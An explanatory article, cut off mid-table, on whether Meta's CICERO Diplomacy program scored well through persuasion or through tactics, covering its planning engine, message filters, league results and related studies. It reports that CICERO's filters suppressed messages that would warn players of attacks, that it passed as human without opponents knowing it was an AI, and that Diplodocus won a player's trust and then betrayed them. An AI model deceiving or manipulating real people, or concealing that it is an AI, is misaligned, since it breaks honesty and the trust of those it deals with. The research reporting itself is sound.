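# How much of CICERO's success at Diplomacy came from persuasion and how much from tactics

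## The game, the program, and the two explanations of its success

CICERO is an artificial intelligence program that plays Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest. Meta presented it in November 2022, after it had scored more than twice the human average in an online league. Diplomacy players both talk and move, so the result has two possible explanations. CICERO may have won people over with its messages, or it may have chosen better moves.

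### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan B. Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The board is a map of Europe before the First World War. Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four spaces are supply centers, which count as points. A power can keep only one army or fleet for each center it holds. A player who reaches 18 centers wins, but most games stop earlier, by agreement or at a fixed date. CICERO's league games ended with the game year 1908. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centers, so ten centers earned four times as much as five.

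Diplomacy has no dice, and every turn opens with talk. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) lets players say anything and doesn't require them to keep their promises. In the online games that concern CICERO, players talk through private messages between two players at a time. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders at once, so they have to commit before finding out who kept their word.

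All units are equally strong, and a space holds only one unit, so an attack by one unit on another fails unless a further unit supports it. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, give an example in which England has a fleet in Norway and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, a neighbouring sea. Both spaces border Sweden. If a Russian fleet holds Sweden and Germany attacks alone, the attack fails. If England supports the German move, the attack has a strength of two against one, so Germany takes Sweden and the Russian fleet must retreat or leave the board. England gives up its fleet's move for that turn, because a supporting unit stays where it is.

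Russia could stop the attack by using a second unit to support its fleet in Sweden, which makes it two against two, or to attack Norway from St. Petersburg, which cancels the English support. The attack can also fail because of a mismatch between the German and English orders. A support order has to name the exact move that the other unit makes, so if Germany sends its fleet anywhere but Sweden, England's order fails. The seven players start out roughly equal and can seldom get past one another alone, so they need allies and have to agree with them on details.

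Some people play the game without messages, a variant called no-press or gunboat Diplomacy. Players can still support one another's units, but they have to guess what the others will do.

### How CICERO chooses orders

Meta's researchers built the program using records of 125,261 games played by people on webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in total. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with a strategic engine that chooses orders, a dialogue model that writes messages to fit them, and filters that discard some of the messages.

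CICERO's strategic engine starts with a model trained to imitate players in human games. The model uses the board and CICERO's conversations to estimate how likely each player is to give each set of orders. On its own, its estimates are easily skewed by false messages. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) shows a position in which the model gave a probability of about 94 percent to England sending an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, and although England had not agreed to this, the model now gave Belgium 85 percent. In human games, people write such thanks after a real agreement. The model had learned to associate the thanks with the move, but not that the agreement causes both.

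A planning algorithm named piKL corrects for this. It assumes that players want a good result but also tend to play the way people usually play, and it gives each of them a modified goal:

U = u − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, which gives the probability of choosing each possible set of orders, and u is the score the player can expect from that policy. The imitation model's forecast is τ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A larger λ moves the algorithm's prediction toward human habit and what the conversation suggests, and away from the orders that would score best for the player. The engine uses a range of λ values because some opponents keep closely to what they have said and others do not.

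The estimates of u come from a separate value model, which was trained through self-play (games between copies of the program). It takes the board and recent orders as input, but no messages. Messages reach the engine through the imitation model.

After predicting the other six players' orders, the engine looks for CICERO's best reply. It adjusts the expected score of each set of orders for how well they fit the conversation, by adding 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that the imitation model assigns to them. If a whole game is worth 1, orders with a tenth of the probability need an expected score only about 0.007 higher to be preferred. The conversation therefore mostly affects the choice between orders of nearly equal value.

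### How CICERO writes messages

For every message, the engine supplies an intent made up of the orders CICERO plans for itself and a set of orders for the recipient, with a rough continuation into the next turn. CICERO's own orders are the engine's actual plan at that moment. The system is designed to use the recipient's orders for persuasion.

The engine first lists the orders that the recipient might plausibly give. It keeps a set of orders only if that set is at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one, both in piKL's forecast and in a model of what people in that position tend to discuss. From the remaining sets, it picks the one with the highest expected score for CICERO. For example, suppose CICERO is England, and Germany will probably send its fleet to the North Sea but might send it to Sweden. If Sweden suits England better, CICERO bases its message to Germany on an intent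 in which the German fleet goes to Sweden.

This is a modest sort of persuasion. The list excludes orders that the recipient would hardly consider, and piKL estimates how likely an order is partly from how much it benefits the player who gives it. Many of CICERO's proposals should therefore suit both sides.

The dialogue model that turns the intent into English has 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers trained it first on general internet text and then on the webDiplomacy conversations. To make it follow intents, they had another model label each training message with the orders the message seemed to be about. They trained the labeling model on games with the most suspicious 5 percent of turns removed, so that it would match words to orders as an honest player would. In an example from Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), CICERO plays France,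 the intent has England supporting France into Burgundy, and the resulting message asks England for that support.

The plan controls the messages fairly well. Two expert players on the research team rated CICERO's unfiltered messages from 126 positions. They found 93 percent consistent with the plan, against 83 percent for a version of the model that was given the board but no intents. They judged 37 percent of CICERO's messages to be of notably high quality by the standard of an average human player.

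CICERO then filters the candidate messages. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in live games they rejected about 53 percent of messages. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A value filter estimates how each message would change the recipient's orders and how much that change would hurt CICERO. When the stakes are high enough, it drops the three worst of eight candidates, which also keeps CICERO from warning some players that it is about to attack them.

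The program recalculates its intents whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest orders when the turn ends. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only through its effect on the current turn's orders, and had no model of how a message might strengthen or damage a relationship over the rest of the game. Strong human players spend much of their effort on these longer-term effects.

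### Two explanations

Meta gave language much of the credit for CICERO's success in its announcement. The company wrote that CICERO negotiated so effectively that people often favored working with it over working with other humans. Meta's *AI GAMEPLAY*, an introduction to the game, presents trust, negotiation and cooperation as the only way to win. On this view, CICERO could not have scored as it did without being persuasive.

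The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a tactical explanation in *On the Diplomacy AI*. He argued that people are quite bad at Diplomacy tactics and that five-minute turns give them very little time to think, which is hardly a problem for a program. He also pointed to an advantage separate from persuasion and tactics. The other players didn't know CICERO was an AI, so they didn't know it would keep pursuing its own interest after a betrayal and couldn't exploit that.

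Mowshowitz called the engine "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" after looking at a sample game. One of CICERO's authors disputed this in a comment quoted on Mowshowitz's site, saying that expert players considered the strategy and tactics extremely strong and saw room for improvement in the dialogue. The tactical explanation can hold whichever of them is right, because CICERO's orders only had to be better than its opponents'. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university report on the study by Wongkamjan and colleagues, attributes the wins more to strategy than to communication. The study started from the observation that the original work had left the matter unclear.

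### What talk can do for a player

"Tactics" here means skill in choosing orders, and "persuasion" means getting other players to change theirs. Talk can also help without persuading anyone, which complicates the contrast.

A player can learn from messages what others are about to do. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays France, is at war with England, and offers a truce. If England accepts, the engine estimates an 85 percent chance that England will withdraw and starts moving French armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, the engine estimates about a 90 percent chance of an attack and leaves the armies in place. If England agrees only on condition that France give up its positions in Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they can defend. An engine without access to the reply would have to choose the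 same moves in all three cases.

Talk also lets willing allies coordinate. If Germany wants Sweden and England would be glad to see Russia lose it, Germany only has to tell England which move to support. England doesn't need persuading, so the eloquence of the message makes no difference.

Germany is persuaded in the strict sense if it had planned to move to the North Sea but moves to Sweden after hearing England's case for it. Wongkamjan and colleagues measure persuasion in roughly this way, by looking for suggested orders that a player adopts but had not planned before the talk.

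Finally, a player can gain through deception, by making another player believe something false. Germany can accept England's offer of support into Sweden and attack Norway instead, while the English fleet spends its turn supporting a move that Germany never makes.

A tactically strong player can do well without any of this. A player who sees from the units' positions that Norway is in danger can have a second unit support the fleet there without sending a message.

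Good orders and good arguments often come together in actual play. In one test game, CICERO, playing France, and one of the researchers, playing Turkey, both wanted Tunis. CICERO suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey called those targets impossible, CICERO spelled out the fleet moves that would lead to Rome, and Turkey gave way. CICERO clearly persuaded Turkey, but it did so by presenting a sequence of orders. A program with the same command of English but a weaker tactical engine would have had less to offer.

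### Why a win rate cannot settle it

A final score combines all these contributions. A program could double the human average with excellent orders and unremarkable messages, or with ordinary orders and loyal allies.

To separate the effects of persuasion and tactics, researchers have to vary one while holding the other fixed. They can leave the engine unchanged and silence or scramble the messages, so that any drop in score measures how much the messages contributed. They can also enter a program in no-press games, where players can't send messages. Neither method distinguishes persuasion from coordination, which requires a record of what players planned before they talked. CICERO's logs contain its plans, and Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their human players to enter theirs before each round of negotiation. For the league games, Brown and colleagues similarly compared the orders CICERO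 gave with those it would have given before any conversation. Comparing promises with final orders can help identify deception, though a player may also break a promise because of an honest change of plan.

The result of even a clean experiment depends on who the other six players are. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one copy of CICERO faced six programs that imitated human talk and human orders. When they let CICERO send about four times as many messages, its average score rose from 32.0 to 50.4 percent. Against six copies of CICERO, the same change raised its score from 14.3 percent, an equal share, to 15.7 percent, a difference close to the margin of error. According to the researchers, friendly players in the human games exchange many messages, so the imitators responded to a large number of friendly messages with friendly moves, whatever the messages contained. They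 concluded that games between programs are a limited way to evaluate an agent that talks.

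## The 40 league games of 2022

Meta tested CICERO against people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. The games were "blitz" games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a whole game fitted into two hours. CICERO played 40 of them between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each game had one copy of CICERO and six people, and it faced 82 different opponents in total. It sent 5,277 messages in 72 hours of play, or about 130 a game.

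### The scores

Bakhtin and colleagues report a mean score of 25.8 percent for CICERO and 12.4 percent for its opponents, which is why they describe its score as "more than double" theirs. The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100 percent. CICERO scored 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3 percent that an average player would expect.

The scoring rule also magnifies a lead, because it squares each player's number of supply centers. Suppose CICERO finishes with seven of the 34 centers and the other 27 are spread evenly, at four and a half per opponent. CICERO has about 50 percent more centers than each opponent, but it gets 29 percent of the score and they get 12 percent each. Two or three extra centers a game are therefore enough to double the average human score. Either a loyal ally or a few good guesses about where an enemy would leave a gap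 could bring in that many.

A player who reaches 18 supply centers scores 100 percent and everyone else scores zero. CICERO averaged 25.8 percent over its 40 games, so it can't have won more than ten of them this way.

CICERO's rank depends on how many games a player must have played to be counted. In the table of scores published by Brown and colleagues, it comes tenth of 83 players, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. It came fourth among the 46 players with more than one game, which puts it in the top 10 percent, and second among the 19 with at least five. The person ahead of it in that last group averaged 35 percent over 11 games, much higher than CICERO's average but over fewer games.

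CICERO also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. Each of the 21 participants could play up to six games, and the organizers ranked them by the average of their best three. That rule favors participants who play more games, and only six played five or more. The tournament was apparently BlitzCon. A commenter in *Meta AI announces Cicero*, an online discussion of the result, said CICERO had won that small tournament under a pseudonym.

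CICERO's opponents varied in skill. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official on 8 December 2022, the research team said that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included newcomers as well as people who had done well in other tournaments. One opponent, posting as Specialist-Regret241, claimed to be a generally poor player but to have done better than CICERO in two games out of three. This player saw a wide range of skill in the league but nobody from the very top of the game, and described the format as new and very niche.

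The table fits that description, with 14 of the 82 opponents averaging zero, 13 of them after a single game. Sound orders help a lot against people who are still learning, but beginners may also be easier to persuade, so the weakness of part of the field doesn't favor either explanation. It does limit what can be concluded about CICERO's level. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* made this point at the time, contrasting CICERO's human-level play with that of Go programs that no person can beat.

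### How good the messages were

The Science paper contains a direct evaluation of CICERO's language. The two experts who rated CICERO's messages in 126 positions also rated messages from two simpler models. One was a plain language model that saw only the conversation. The other also saw the board and the recent moves, but was not given intents.

| Model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
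|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 61.90% | 76.19% | 20.64% |
| With the board | 84.13% | 83.33% | 29.37% |
| With the board and intents (CICERO) | 87.30% | 92.86% | 37.30% |

Knowledge of the board does the most to stop the model from writing about impossible things. The intents then make its messages match CICERO's plans more often. Even the plain model's messages matched the plan three times out of four, presumably because many messages commit the sender to very little and many plans are obvious.

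The raters chose the positions themselves because they found them interesting. They knew that a program had written every message, but not which version had written each one. This is a reasonable way to compare three models, but it doesn't measure how the messages affected players, because nobody in the exercise received a message and then chose orders. A real opponent could ignore a proposal that the raters gave top marks, or agree to an important support order through a dull "ok" that they gave none.

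The test of the value filter also measured only opinions about messages. When experts had a preference between messages the filter kept and messages it dropped, they favored the kept ones 62 percent of the time.

### No test of talk against people

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test of how CICERO's dialogue affected its score against human players. The league had no comparison group, because CICERO talked in all 40 games and used the same system throughout.

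The team confirmed on Reddit, as MetaAI_Official, that they had not tested a dialogue-free agent, or a language model without intents, with human players. Such an agent would probably frustrate people and make them unlikely to cooperate with it, and they would soon recognize it as an AI.

That is a sensible reason not to enter a silent program in a league whose players came to negotiate. The team was also predicting that a silent CICERO would have scored worse. But people may shun a silent player simply for being silent, so a program that sent friendly, competent but unpersuasive messages might have escaped the penalty. The team's answer doesn't rule that out.

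The supplement contains two indirect comparisons. In the first, Brown and colleagues looked at support between players in the league games. They compared the orders CICERO gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken. They counted a support as coordinated if one player backed another's move and the other player made that move.

CICERO's actual orders produced 2.6 coordinated supports per game, while the orders it had planned before the conversation would have produced about 2.1. Conversation therefore gave CICERO roughly one more coordinated support every two games. It also raised the number of supports that changed the outcome of a move from 1.1 to about 1.5 per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5 coordinated supports and 1.7 that changed an outcome. The best evidence in the original work for the tactical explanation is that CICERO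 outscored these players even though they cooperated with one another more successfully than it did with them.

This is still weak evidence because the comparison changes only CICERO's orders. The human players' orders stay as they were in the real game, where CICERO's messages could already have influenced them. If CICERO talked Germany into attacking Russia, Germany attacks Russia in both versions. The comparison therefore mostly captures how CICERO adapted to the messages it received, and misses much of the effect of the messages it sent. Counting supports also misses truces, which may be worth more than any joint attack because they free a player's units for another front.

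The other comparison comes from simulated games, 280 for each pairing. Brown and colleagues built a version of CICERO that sent no messages and ignored dialogue when planning. Against six programs that imitated human players, this version scored 10.8 percent, compared with 32.0 percent for the full CICERO. Against six copies of CICERO, it scored 10.5 percent, compared with an equal share of 14.3 percent. Removing both abilities thus lowered the score by two thirds against the imitation programs and by about a quarter against the copies of CICERO. Because both were removed at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the ability to influence others and how much from losing the ability to learn their plans.

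Message quality made no visible difference against the imitators. CICERO scored 35.8 percent without its nonsense filters and 35.5 percent without intents or any filtering, both slightly above the full system's 32.0. The filters discard many messages, so CICERO sends more without them, and the score against the imitators depended on how many it sent. But the score fell to 25.8 percent when the researchers weakened the engine by replacing its value model, which estimates how good a position is, with one trained only on human games.

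These simulations suggest that talking matters a great deal, that judging positions well also matters, and that wording hardly matters. Wording probably matters more with human players, because an ally who receives a garbled proposal can ask what it means or work with someone else.

### How people read the result

Meta announced CICERO on 22 November 2022, the day the paper appeared online. The company wrote in its announcement that how a Diplomacy player talks can matter even more than how they move their pieces. It added that players wouldn't work with a program unless it talked like a real person, showed empathy and built relationships. Many players would accept that claim. Meta offered the league score as proof that CICERO had mastered this side of the game, but a score can't show that.

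Much of the press followed Meta's account. The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022) credited the program with "skills of negotiation, trickery and forethought" and reported that CICERO wins more often than not. CICERO had at most ten outright victories in 40 games, so that can't be true in the ordinary sense of winning. Bakhtin and colleagues don't say in how many games it merely finished ahead of everyone else.

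Journalists disagreed about CICERO's honesty. Popular Science ran the headline *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, while Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* said the program never "intentionally" lies. Whether CICERO deceived its opponents is a separate question from why it scored well, but both descriptions encouraged readers to attribute its score to its messages. Rock Paper Shotgun praised its ability to work out who needed persuading and to persuade them in effective natural language.

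Science's own news story, reprinted as USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), reported more divided opinions. Yoram Bachrach, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on Diplomacy, called the results spectacular. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiating programs at the University of Southern California, found the work impressive and important but questioned how much the dialogue had contributed compared with the planning. He pointed out that experts had rated about 10 percent of the messages as inconsistent with CICERO's plan or with the board, which he said "suggests it's saying a lot of crap."

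Gratch's figure comes from the ratings in the table above, which the experts gave to messages before filtering. The messages that reached players should have been better, since in one test the nonsense filters caught 83 percent of the bad ones. Some errors still got through. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that CICERO had suggested it. Errors like this make it harder to believe that CICERO was a master negotiator, but they don't show that the other nine tenths of its messages were useless.

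Some readers asked whether the best program for the silent version of the game, given a mediocre ability to chat, would have done about as well in the same league. The question was reasonable because Diplodocus, a related program that played without talking, already existed. After watching a filmed game in which one person faced six copies of CICERO, some viewers thought the dialogue mattered a lot, but another couldn't tell whether the copies would have made the same moves regardless of what anyone said.

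### Short turns and hidden identities

The conditions of the league bear on that thought experiment, because they affected how good CICERO's dialogue had to be.

A person who splits five minutes between six opponents has less than a minute for each and no time to study the board. Brown and colleagues gave CICERO a separate machine for each of the six conversations and another to keep its orders up to date, and it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. Zvi Mowshowitz is surely right that the clock hurts human tactics, but it also hurts human diplomacy. A person who has to neglect three opponents to talk properly to the other three loses chances to cooperate, however persuasive they are.

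CICERO's designers had it try to write to every other player at the start of every turn for the first two years of each game. After that, it tried to write whenever its initial plan had it and another player supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the top 5 percent of players on webDiplomacy sent almost two and a half times as many messages per turn as the average. Some of CICERO's advantage may therefore have come from prompt and reliable messages that weren't especially persuasive, which a simple division between words and moves leaves out.

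Short turns also made mistakes less damaging. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped CICERO's errors go unquestioned, as did the fact that people make similar errors. The team had originally aimed for games with 24-hour turns but, according to MetaAI_Official, switched because such a game can last for months and they couldn't collect enough of them. The change probably made CICERO look better, though. People send about as many messages in the slow format, but the messages are much longer, and players have time to question an odd remark. Blitz games would be easier than slow ones both for a tactically strong program with serviceable English and for a persuasive program that sometimes contradicts itself. But the persuasive program would have more to gain from a slow game, where there is time to build an argument.

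The researchers also kept CICERO's identity secret, which Mowshowitz counted as a further advantage. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but nobody told the players about CICERO until the study was over. Players couldn't see one another's usernames during a game, so a betrayal in one game didn't harm CICERO's reputation in the next. No message in any of the 40 games suggested that a player had recognized the program, though one person voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts in a chat after a game.

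CICERO's dialogue model allowed it to pass for human over 40 games of negotiation, which no silent engine could have done in this league. Passing for human earned CICERO the ordinary trust that one stranger gives another at the start of a game. This contributed to its score, because people might have treated a known machine very differently. Brown and colleagues gave this as a reason for not revealing that CICERO was a program. In their earlier experiments with the silent game, several players said they had tried to work out which player was the program so that they could attack it, but they often couldn't tell without any messages to go on.

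## Diplodocus, a related program that played without talking

Diplodocus is a program for no-press Diplomacy, the version of the game without messages. Meta's researchers published it in October 2022, the month before the company announced CICERO, and all eight of its authors also worked on CICERO. The two programs share planning and training code, according to ALLAN-DIP's *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, a public copy of the released software. Diplodocus's games against people therefore give an idea of how well an engine of this kind can play using orders alone.

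### Why pure self-play failed with people

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess, a program can become very hard to beat just by playing itself. Self-play leads toward a strategy that doesn't lose on average to anyone, so the program needs no knowledge of how people play. Self-play doesn't guarantee this in seven-player Diplomacy, because players have to cooperate and can do so in many different ways.

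Meta's researchers ran into this problem with DORA, an earlier program that learned from self-play without human games. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) first tried the method on a two-player variant, France against Austria. DORA averaged 87 percent over 26 games against top players of that variant, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

The researchers then trained a version of DORA for the seven-player game. One copy of it scored 11 percent against six copies of SearchBot, an older program built from human games, where an equal share would have been 14.3 percent. One copy of SearchBot scored only 1.1 percent against six copies of DORA. DORA also did poorly with a second version of itself that differed only in its random starting point. A single copy of either version scored between 3 and 8 percent against six copies of the other.

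Bakhtin and colleagues blame mismatched conventions. Suppose France and Germany would both gain from attacking a neighbor. One has to attack while the other supports that exact move. Either country can be the attacker, as long as both players expect it. Self-play settles on one arrangement, but nothing in the training favors the one people use. A program whose convention differs from that of its human partners therefore supports moves they don't make.

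### Self-play with a penalty

Diplodocus also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for straying from human habits. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, began with a model that imitates people. They trained it on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy.net, using only orders from the higher-rated half of the players. The model gives a probability τ(a) to every set of orders a. In the self-play games, each player then pursues the same modified goal as in CICERO's planning:

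U = u − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

The first term rewards the player's policy π for its expected score. The second is the penalty for departing from human habit, in which

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

This sum is zero if the player chooses each order exactly as often as people do, and it grows when the player favors orders that people seldom give. Raising λ from zero to a very large value moves the method from pure self-play to pure imitation.

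Once the calculation settles, the probability of each set of orders is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average score those orders would bring. Suppose people in some position defend 90 percent of the time and attack 10 percent, and attacking scores 0.02 more on average, where a whole game is worth 1. A player with λ = 0.1 attacks about 12 percent of the time, only slightly more often than people do. At λ = 0.01 the player attacks 45 percent of the time, and at 0.001 it practically always attacks.

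How closely a given opponent follows habit is unknown, so against people Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. In the example, this would put the probability of an attack at about 64 percent. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, which leaves it almost free to play whatever scores best. On the first turn, however, it uses higher values to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

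On each turn of a training game, one neural network proposes up to 50 sets of orders for each player. The search compares these over 256 rounds, looking one turn ahead, while a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are. Both networks then train on the search results. The imitation model never changes, so the pull toward human play persists however long training lasts. The team made two versions. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus-Low trained with values of 0.0001 and 0.1, which let it stray further from human play.

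The permanent penalty made a large difference. The researchers also trained a program that started from human games but had no penalty afterwards, and it gradually drifted away from human play. Against a mixed population of other programs, it scored 15 percent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent.

### Two hundred games against people

The team tested four programs in a tournament of 200 no-press games, 50 for each program. The programs were the two versions of Diplodocus, DORA, and BRBot, which had learned to play against opponents who behave exactly as the imitation model predicts. Each game had one program and six people, with five minutes per turn. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts and came from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They knew that each game included a program, but not which player it was. The organizers paid them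 by the hour because prizes for results might have encouraged collusion.

Bakhtin and colleagues ranked the 43 participants with at least five games by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and the power the player was assigned. The table lists the top six and DORA, with one standard error after each score.

| Rank | Participant | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
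| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Two people averaged more, but one had played two games and the other one. Both versions scored about three standard errors above an equal share, so they were clearly better than the average participant. The gap between Diplodocus and the best humans is much too small to show that Diplodocus was better, as the researchers acknowledge. They also caution that the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

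Three expert players also reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, though they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low very weak, while the other two thought it exceptional or very strong.

A silent game may test more than tactics. DORA scored 13 percent, although the same training method had beaten top players at France against Austria, a two-player game where calculation counts for nearly everything and there is nobody to cooperate with. The experts saw plain tactical blunders in DORA's seven-player games, but they also complained that it attacked too many neighbors at once, failed to support potential allies and made no allowance for people who bear grudges. Some of Diplodocus's advantage over DORA was therefore probably social, because it chose orders that fitted what people expected and people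 could work with it.

### Signaling with orders

No-press players signal their intentions through their orders. A player can order a unit to support another player's unit where it stands, even if nobody is threatening that unit. The order has little tactical value, but everyone sees it when the turn ends, and the supporting unit gives up its own move. Players also read intentions from whether a neighbor builds armies or fleets.

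Diplodocus made many moves of this kind. One expert praised Diplodocus-Low for signaling alliances in very human ways, through its builds and support orders, though another found many of its supports meaningless. One expert thought BRBot overdid the signaling by sending friendly signals to every other power, which was no more informative than sending none, and that it still attacked when it had an opening.

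*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about unexpected AI behavior, includes Markus Zijlstra's recollections of some of his games with Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert player who worked on CICERO. In one game he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home center, which players of the silent game would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units where they stood. The supports served no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took them to mean "I want to work with you". He began to cooperate and left himself a little open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

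Diplodocus won Zijlstra's trust and took advantage of it without sending a message, so a program's betrayal of an ally doesn't prove that it used talk to form the alliance. Diplodocus may not have planned the betrayal when it sent the first support. Its search looks one turn ahead and starts afresh every turn, and one of the experts noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances each time. However, its networks take recent orders as input, so they could learn that players tend to leave a supportive neighbor alone. A support on one turn and an attack on the next could each have been the best-scoring choice at the time.

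Diplodocus's way of playing Germany also worked partly through its effect on other players. Germany usually relies on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early on and sent them toward Scandinavia. Zijlstra found this extremely unintuitive, because fleets are of little use for defending Germany and the plan depended on France not attacking from the west. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, in his view because they didn't see a Germany made up of fleets as a threat. He also described the opening as a strong pitch for Diplodocus's preferred alliance. The opening got very good results, but he doesn't play it in full himself because it makes the whole game depend on one neighbor's goodwill.

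These are one player's memories, told years later for a paper that collects surprising cases, so we can't tell from them how often such things happened or how many points they earned. They do show that silent players can influence one another. When CICERO gained an ally in its league games, its orders may have been part of the reason, though an observer would naturally credit its messages.

### How far the result carries over to CICERO

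CICERO's league score looks like much weaker evidence of persuasion beside these figures. CICERO averaged 25.8 percent against six people, and the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 26 and 27 percent. Both programs' opponents averaged about 12 percent, so Diplodocus, which came from the same team as CICERO, scored about twice as much as its human opponents without sending them messages.

The match between the numbers is partly luck. The two events had different players, and the no-press games usually ran longer, which gives a stronger player more time to build a lead. The scoring may also have differed, because Bakhtin and colleagues generally used the sum-of-squares rule but let the human host choose the scoring in anonymous games against people.

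The engines also differ in how they plan and how they were trained. CICERO takes its conversations into account when it plans, and the λ it uses for its own orders is thirty times Diplodocus's value. Bakhtin and colleagues explain in the CICERO paper that simulating conversations during self-play would have taken too much computation. They instead tied CICERO's training to a joint model of all the players' orders in human games, which preserves some of the coordination that people had achieved by talking. For Diplodocus, they set the imitation model to predict play in games without messages. If Diplodocus had played in CICERO's league, it would have predicted that its neighbors would play as people do when nobody can talk.

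The opponents' silence is a bigger obstacle. In a no-press game, nobody holds a player's silence against them, and six people who can't talk will struggle to organize against a leader. In CICERO's league, opponents could have agreed in a few messages to stop a strong neighbor, and a player who answered nobody would have been an obvious target. A player relying on good orders alone might therefore have scored lower there than in the no-press tournament.

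The experts had similar doubts about Diplodocus-High, the version that ranked first. One thought it made little effort to cooperate and kept fighting when attacked, as many great no-press players do, and predicted that "it will not hold up in press games". Another saw it repeatedly propose the same alliance after the other player had declined. A person or CICERO could have asked why or offered something else in a message, but Diplodocus could respond only through its next set of orders.

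## One hundred and eighty games with CICERO's messages stripped or scrambled

Wongkamjan and colleagues studied what a player gains by talking, which the Diplodocus tournament couldn't measure because nobody could talk in it. They ran 180 games, each between seven copies of CICERO with the same strategic engine. Three copies could send messages, and the other four played gunboat, or without messages. The researchers varied what those three could send and compared how many supply centers they ended up with.

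The kind of message made almost no measurable difference, which the researchers took as support for the tactical explanation. But their results are also consistent with a fairly large effect of language, and the design hides some of the ways talk can help.

### Three kinds of messages

In 60 games, the talkers used CICERO's full dialogue system. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through, so they could propose a joint attack but couldn't make small talk. In the last 60, they sent messages picked at random from records of earlier games, matched by the sender's power, the recipient's power and the game year. If England wrote to Germany in 1903, for example, it sent a message that England had sent Germany in 1903 of an earlier game, which was unlikely to fit the current board.

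All three talkers in each game had the same kind of message. The researchers drew the talkers and their powers at random and stopped each game after 14 movement turns, or seven game years. Each turn allowed ten minutes for talk, twice as long as in the league.

One game in the records ended with Germany on 10 centers, Turkey on 9, Russia on 6, Italy on 5, France on 4, and Austria and England on none. The powers that talked, France, Germany and Turkey, averaged 7.7 centers, against 2.8 for the silent powers. A single game can easily turn out this way by chance.

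### Turning messages into orders

To pick out the messages about game actions, the researchers needed a program that could recognize such actions in ordinary English. They used Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a structure a machine can read. In one of their examples, Austria tells Italy, "Let's work on our plan, I'm moving to Brest". With the labels spelled out, the parse looks like this:

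```
move-01
    ARG1 (what moves):  a unit
        country:        Austria
    ARG2 (where to):    a province
        name:           Brest
```

The label "move-01" stands for one sense of the verb "move", and ARG1 and ARG2 are the roles that go with it. The parse drops the first half of the sentence because that half names no action. The parse is not a complete order because it leaves out where the Austrian unit is now and whether it is an army or a fleet, both of which Italy could see on the map.

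Most messages are incomplete in this way. Human annotators, trained with the help of Diplomacy experts, labeled 8,878 utterances from games between people. The utterances ranged from one word to several sentences. The annotators also saw who was writing to whom, the season and, where available, the positions of the units.

| What the annotators found | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game action | 4,412 | 50% |
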